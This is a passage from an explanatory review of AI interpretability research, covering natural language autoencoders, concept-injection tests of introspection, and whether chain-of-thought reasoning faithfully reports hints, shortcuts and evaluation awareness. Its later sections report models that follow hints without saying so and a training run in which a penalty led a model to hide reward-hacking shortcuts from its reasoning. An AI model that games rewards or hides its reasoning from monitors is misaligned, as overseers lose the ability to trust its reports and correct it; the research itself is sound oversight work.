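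Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that this is a version of Lewis's signalling game, with the describer as sender and the reconstructor as receiver. As with the lanterns, more than one code works equally well. If the describer wrote "Spain" for "France" and vice versa, and the reconstructor reversed the swap, the reconstructed vectors would not change, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

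*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a practical test of the same point, in which researchers started some autoencoders from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. According to Denamganaï, such an autoencoder reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, though readers would find about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. So when a description makes sense, much of the reason is the summaries that training started from.

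Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their system's descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the choice of words probably carried little hidden information. A describer can also score well by quoting the input without interpreting anything. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a version that read vectors from twelve positions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens and no description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system.

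Many claims in the descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the describer for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses single claims to test whether the reconstruction depends on them, and finds that it can depend on a phrase even when what the phrase states is false.

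More training may not reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's work, while Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became better at predicting behaviour. The increase slowed when they instead trained the describer to convey the range of vectors that would fit a description.

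All these false claims are about the text, so anyone can check them. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to check, but researchers can test some of them by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Unlike a reconstruction score, this result is evidence that the model uses something close to what the description reported.

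Denamganaï asked instead whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. Gains are measured as a share of the distance between the reader's score with shuffled evidence and a perfect score, so if shuffled evidence gave 0.5, a gain of 12% would mean 0.56. A language model gained 12% from the descriptions for one target model and about 25% for another, compared with 92–100% from the conversation itself. It gained 19% from an Activation Oracle's answers. Other readers found it much easier to use the descriptions to identify which conversation a vector came from than to reject a false detail.

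That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody needs a description of something they can read in the conversation. So Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, which can't be determined by reading the conversation. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Descriptions can therefore omit information that is present in a state, as well as add information that isn't.

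A similar complication affects Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most impressive practical result. They gave an automated investigator a model with a hidden motive to exploit the known biases of the system that graded it. Using descriptions of the model's internal states, the investigator could discover the motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the one under investigation, so it had already learned from the made-up documents about those biases. When it wrote "known reward model biases", it might have been reading the other model's state or drawing on what both models had learned. The difference matters for working out what the state means, though not for finding the motive.

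### When a model describes its own states

In a self-report, the network interprets its own internal states. Training shaped its earlier states for use by its later layers, but for predicting text and completing tasks rather than for describing the states, so its apparent advantage in interpreting them may not make its descriptions accurate. The network is also trained on many human accounts of introspection, so it can write a convincing one without any access to its own activations.

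*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the network, not through the model's reading of its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register its state before putting it into words. A model with a sudden tendency to write "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with that word and be right by accident.

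Lindsey's experiments, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, planted a concept in Claude's activations and asked whether Claude noticed.

1. Record the model's vector for a request to talk about some word, such as "bread", and subtract the average vector for the same request about other words.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
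3. On some trials, add the vector to the residual stream while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought, identifies the concept, and reports the thought before naming the concept.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would also give none in about one of every twenty such sets of 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

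Noticing the injection is more significant than naming the concept. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model could name it without recognising anything about its own state. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that critics of simpler tests accept that the vector has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. Lindsey also checked that injections did not make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In many failures, the injection influenced the answer but Claude did not recognise it. After an injection of "ocean", Claude once denied having any injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm.

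In another of Lindsey's experiments, which didn't ask about injections, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. Claude then called it an accident. If they also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude apparently used a record of its earlier state, somewhat like a message to itself, to decide whether it had meant to write the word.

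Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, repeated the injection test on a much larger scale in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They used 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest rate of reporting an injection at any layer** | 53.9% | 31.7% |
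| **Highest rate of naming the right concept at any layer** | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| **False alarms without an injection** | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| **Share of wrong guesses that were "apple"** | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, those guesses should have been related to it. When the injection stopped before the answer began, Qwen reported it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that the injection then pushes some answers towards the right word. If so, the state that informs the report means something like "this is abnormal", and an experimenter who took the whole answer as a reading of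 the injected concept would overestimate what the model had detected.

Even the detection rates should be treated as overestimates. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported an injection. At many other layers, though, Qwen said that a different model had received an injection as often as it said so of itself.

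There is also evidence that models' internal states contain information missing from their self-reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model's answers usually denied an injection, though its internal probabilities showed signs of detecting one. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern. When their models' answers denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal before later layers suppressed them.

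Training can make the reports much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of further training raised detection of planted vectors to as much as 95.5%, with 71.2% of new concepts correctly identified and no false alarms. On a teleosemantic view, rewarding a model for reporting planted vectors correctly also gives its reporting mechanism the function of responding to them, which makes the mechanism a consumer of those states. That function wouldn't automatically extend to the states that arise in ordinary use.

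### From a label to a claim

Most of these methods produce a word or a theme, and neither can be true or false by itself. Chalmers argues that researchers should aim for "propositional interpretability", which describes a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is large or wanting to win a game. The long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

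The idea comes partly from Lewis, who invented the signalling game. In 1974 he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly that much about a neural network. Lewis's format for the answer included an attitude, its degree, a time and a proposition. The state for French towns shows what each addition to a label contributes.

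| What the description includes | Example | What could be false |
|---|---|---|
| **A label** | French town | only the claim that this label fits the feature |
| **A label and what it applies to** | Montval is in France | the proposition |
| **A proposition, an attitude, a degree and a time** | the model now judges, with a probability of 0.9, that Montval is in France | the proposition, and separately the report about the model |

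The last row contains two claims, the model's judgement and the report that the model makes it, and one can be true while the other is false. If Montval is in Switzerland, the judgement is false, but the report may still be true. Someone who wants to catch a network in an error needs an accurate report of its mistaken judgement.

One of several obstacles Chalmers lists is binding concepts together. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in France, a list of active features might contain both names and both countries without showing who lives where. Feng and colleagues trained probes for names, countries and the links between them. These probes can recover "Greg lives in Italy", but only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose beforehand. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose beforehand, but they mostly yield individual concepts.

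Attitudes are harder still, because existing methods mostly look for something like belief, and researchers rarely have independent knowledge of a model's goals. A candidate belief can also show up with some prompts and not others. After researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when a prompt said that Rome has a tower and left the name for the model to complete, it did not answer "Eiffel Tower". A log of attitudes could also be endless, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes that either it or something else is true. Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes.

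On many philosophical theories, including the historical ones, the network's activations and weights don't determine the content of its attitudes either. For example, what "water" refers to depends on what the liquid in the surroundings is. Chalmers proposes including facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise using a description such as "the clear liquid around here". He also allows "generalized" attitudes, with requirements so weak that a thermostat meets them, to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. This is close to Artiga's liberalism about hormones.

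Describing models can write that a model "believes" something without any evidence of a belief, even though their ability to write whole sentences about beliefs seems to get past some of these obstacles. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an Activation Oracle to answer the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", presenting the two options in both orders to cancel any preference for the last one. If the oracle answers "evaluation", it may have detected only that the text looks like a test.

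Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this kind of awareness in the descriptions of Opus 4.6's states. In 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned it in its output. Making the prompts more realistic generally made such descriptions less common. The results would be the same if the state only reflected how much a prompt resembled a test.

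Another of their experiments comes closer to identifying a belief. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took a description of the model's state, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not replace any even number with an odd one, so it seems to have worked by changing what the model took to earn a reward. That would affect its answer only if the model also had something like a goal of earning the reward. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used the model through Anthropic's public interface.

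## Reading the reasoning that a model writes for itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, or CoT. This text falls between an internal state and an external sign, because the model uses it in later steps and people can also read it. It is usually in ordinary English, but developers mostly reward models for their final answers, not for explaining themselves in the reasoning. A reader therefore still has to find out whether the model uses the words with their ordinary English meanings.

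### How a written token becomes part of the computation

Suppose a model has to work out 7 + 8 × 2.

1. The model runs on the question and writes "16".
2. On the next run, "16" has its own position, with a vector that starts at the first layer.
3. Attention combines information from "16" with information from the "7" in the question, and the model writes "23".

Because information moves only upwards within a forward pass, a result that first appears in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. A 50-layer network that answers immediately can perform at most 50 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes a hundred tokens first, the sequence can be about a hundred times as long. But a token chosen from 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, much less than the vector of thousands of numbers it came from can hold. The model also carries forward more than the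 words, because attention gives later positions access to the lower-layer activations at earlier ones.

*State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as a device that lets a process continue across separate cycles of computation. It uses "reasoning tokens" for the tokens in this role and "reasoning text" for the same tokens as a person would read them in English. The English reading is one hypothesis about the content the tokens carry.

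The model's written reasoning is a message to its later self, like a diary, and it fits the sender-receiver pattern well. On Millikan's rule, "16" means that 8 × 2 is 16, because adding 7 to it gives the right answer only if that is true. Here the rule agrees with the English reading, but the two could differ. A model that always wrote "17" for sixteen and read it back as sixteen would calculate just as well, like a describer and reconstructor that both swap "France" and "Spain". A model that has learned from human text is unlikely to start with such a code, but a reward for correct answers doesn't rule it out.

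*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested which parts of a model's written reasoning matter in multiplication and similar problems. Removing everything except numbers and symbols made little difference. The researchers then replaced the written numbers with special tokens that each stored a whole number. This worked better than ordinary text for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but it worked less well on problems where the tokens had to store larger numbers. Performance on these tasks depended mostly on the intermediate results and very little on the sentences around them.

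### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Natural-language reasoning is hard to check step by step because people can interpret a sentence in several ways. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on records of a search algorithm, where every line has an exact meaning.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The algorithm, A\*, gives each cell it considers a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps to reach the cell and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. If a cell is 6 steps from the start, and the goal is 3 columns and 4 rows away, its score is 6 + 7 = 13. The algorithm repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score. Its record lists each cell that it considers or finishes with, together with g and h, so a program can check whether the record describes a legal search of the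 maze.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from solutions alone. Another learned to write the search record before the solution. A third learned from shuffled records, so each maze came with its correct solution but the search record from another maze.

| What came before the solution in training | Mazes of the training kind solved | Cave-like mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid record (training kind) |
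|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| **A search of the same maze** | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| **A search of a different maze** | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The model trained on irrelevant records did at least as well as the one trained on correct records. Further training that rewarded correct solutions widened the gap. On the kind of maze they were trained on, the model with irrelevant records then solved 99.5% and the other solved 89.6%, and the irrelevant records never became valid. In a similar pair of models trained on cave-like mazes, the same kind of reward raised the success rate of the model trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

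A trace can therefore help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. Anyone who read the third model's traces as an account of how it solved the maze would be wrong every time. It is less clear whether the second model also ignored what its traces described, because the validity test is strict. One illegal step makes a trace invalid, even if the trace runs to thousands of tokens, but a trace with a single error could still be useful.

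Another experiment suggests that content did matter for some of the models. When the researchers shuffled only a small share of the records, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency is what helps. But we would expect the same pattern from a receiver that relies on a sign when it is mostly right, does worse when it is sometimes irrelevant, and stops using it when it is always irrelevant. A more direct test would be to change one line of a correct record and see whether the model's path changes.

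### Dots that help

If irrelevant records help, perhaps any extra tokens would. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau and colleagues, showed that small transformers can learn to use rows of dots in place of worked steps on certain artificial problems, but only under special conditions. When the training data mixed dots with worked steps adapted to each problem, the dots didn't help the models on the longer problems.

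Larger models now gain from filler without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave two open models questions followed by filler and then a request for the answer. On questions whose answer was the sum of two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On another task, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

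The dots are the same whatever the question, so by Skyrms's measure they carry no information about it. But the activations at each dot's position do depend on the question, because attention brings information forward from it. The extra positions let the network do more calculations in parallel. Attention can't bring information backward, so the network can't use positions before the question to work on it. This explains why filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer.

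In this case the vehicles are the activations computed at the dots, and a person reading the text would learn nothing about them. An ordinary sentence such as "Let me think about this carefully" might help a model for the same reason as a row of dots, and its English meaning would then play no part in how it helped.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Other researchers have asked whether the influences on a model's answer appear in its written reasoning. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this work by adding features to prompts that biased the model's answers. The answers shifted, but the features didn't appear in the reasoning. This counts against the simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

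In 2025 Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open models.

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
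3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to that option.
4. For those cases, have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

With 498 questions, this produced 10,276 influenced answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depended on the hint, at 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key but only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier choice.

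Such figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had found 59%. A second way of classifying Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The method also counts some coincidences as influence, since a model that changed its answer for an unrelated reason could choose the hinted option by chance. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Chua and Evans found that the DeepSeek model without training in reasoning described the influence of a cue only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

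A sign can leave something out and still be accurate. One lantern can show Revere the right route without showing him which regiment is coming. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is this kind of incompleteness. That defence applies when the text gives only some of the causes of the answer, but not when it presents an argument from chemistry as the reason for an answer that came from the professor. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. In those settings a missing cause could matter as much as a false one.

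### When the answer depends on the text

A network can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. If the prompt contains "the answer is A", attention can bring that information directly to the position where the model answers. The model would then not need a sentence acknowledging the hint, and rewarding right answers would not favour writing one. We should expect the text to reveal more about the hint's role when the network has to work something out in writing to use it.

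*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested that expectation. The researchers chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so if it answered correctly when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues discuss a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer to the problem is the riddle's answer plus 4. The researchers also measured how well the model could solve each clue without writing any reasoning.

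They then examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly contained neither the steps of the model's reasoning nor a mention of the clue, and the researchers may have mislabelled even those. A separate model, given only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

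This is the strongest evidence that written reasoning can help produce a model's answer, but the result depends on what we count as faithful. A stricter test required models to mention that they were using a clue, and they did not do so reliably even when the clues were hard. METR illustrates the difference with an imaginary model whose clue is "7 + 8 × 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The remark about the dream is false, but the arithmetic is correct and leads to the answer. On a teleosemantic view, we should expect such a passage to be reliable about intermediate results like the 16, but not necessarily about where the sum came from, if the later steps use only the results.

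METR's experiment also had favourable conditions, because the researchers used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues and excluded clues that the models couldn't reliably solve even with written reasoning. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested eleven newer models without forcing them to use the clues. Every model silently followed simple clues more often than it chose the same wrong option without a clue, by between 3 and 38 percentage points. For clues that required calculation, the largest difference was 5 points. Dhoot and Hao note that some models may have ignored the harder clues because they couldn't work them out, so this result alone doesn't show that the models would have written out the calculation.

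They also measured how much each model needs written reasoning, by subtracting its accuracy when it had to answer at once from its accuracy with reasoning. One hint gave the number of the suggested option as the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, which is 2, or C if A is 0. Most of the models needed to write something to solve hints of this type, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A task that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may therefore reveal nothing about how another model solves it.

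New designs could reduce how much of its reasoning a model needs to write down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence.

Models also write out their steps when they don't need to. In every combination of model and task that Dhoot and Hao tested, the model followed a hint without mentioning it less than 30% of the time, even where it could have solved the hint silently. This is presumably a habit from training, but further training can remove a habit more easily if the model's calculations don't depend on it.

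### A penalty on the producer

Google observed such a change while developing Gemini 4 Argon, its 2026 model. In training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly thought that the penalty was working. In a comparable run in which the reasoning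 was hidden from the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sign weakened. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions took a shortcut at the start, and that the reasoning behind an honest solution never mentions one. The reasoning would fail to mention about 11 of the 100 shortcuts, so a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would have an 11/911, or 1.2%, chance of containing one. By the end, 126 solutions would take a shortcut, about 46 of them without mentioning it, and the chance would be 46/920, or 5%. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut would still be some evidence of an honest solution, but the chance that the solution contained one would be about four times as high.

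The result resembles signalling games in which sender and receiver no longer share interests. Before the penalty, mentions of a shortcut went to the model's own later steps, which training rewarded for the same outcome. The penalty added a second consumer of the text, and revealing a shortcut to it lowered the reward. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, which would lose it the reward for the task, or by no longer mentioning the shortcut, which would lose it nothing unless later steps needed the words. Training seems to have moved the model towards leaving out the words. Most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end of the run, either because later steps did use those words or because the run was too short to remove them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise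 what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty can have this effect even if it doesn't target shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training open models with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning read as though they were solving the problem, probably because the original model usually wrote like that and the penalty favoured similar text whatever the model was doing.

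### What a reader can infer, and how to check it

What someone needs to check depends on what they want to conclude from the text.

| What the reader infers | What would check it |
|---|---|
| **The answer depends on this intermediate result** | change the result in the text, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes to match |
| **These words mean to the model what they mean in English** | paraphrase them, which should leave the answer alone, then change their meaning, which should not |
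| **The hint influenced the answer, as the text reports** | ask the question with and without the hint |
| **Nothing else influenced the answer** | vary each suspected influence, and find out whether the model could have used it without writing |
| **The model took no shortcut** | inspect the solution itself, and find out whether training ever penalised talk of shortcuts |

The first two checks are versions of Harding's test for use. They are easier to do on text than on activations because an experimenter can edit one sentence without disturbing the rest. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others, so a positive result on arithmetic doesn't justify the same conclusion about legal advice. A negative result can be hard to interpret, because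 a model whose answer survives a change to one step may have ignored that step or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

The fourth inference is the hardest to support, because nobody can list everything that might influence an answer. Self-reports about activations have the same weakness.

Readers also take longer reasoning as a sign of a harder problem. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of their models' records with the number of steps that A\* needed. On mazes of the kind used in training, longer records almost always went with harder problems (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on a different kind of maze the correlation was only 0.02. Length indicated difficulty only where training had linked the two, and an observer who tested only familiar mazes would have missed this limit.

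Finally, a reader needs to know whether a text is the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or the answer given to the user. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating these tokens as thoughts, notes that some commercial models show users only a summary. Using a rough count of keywords, Young found that the twelve models mentioned an influential hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.
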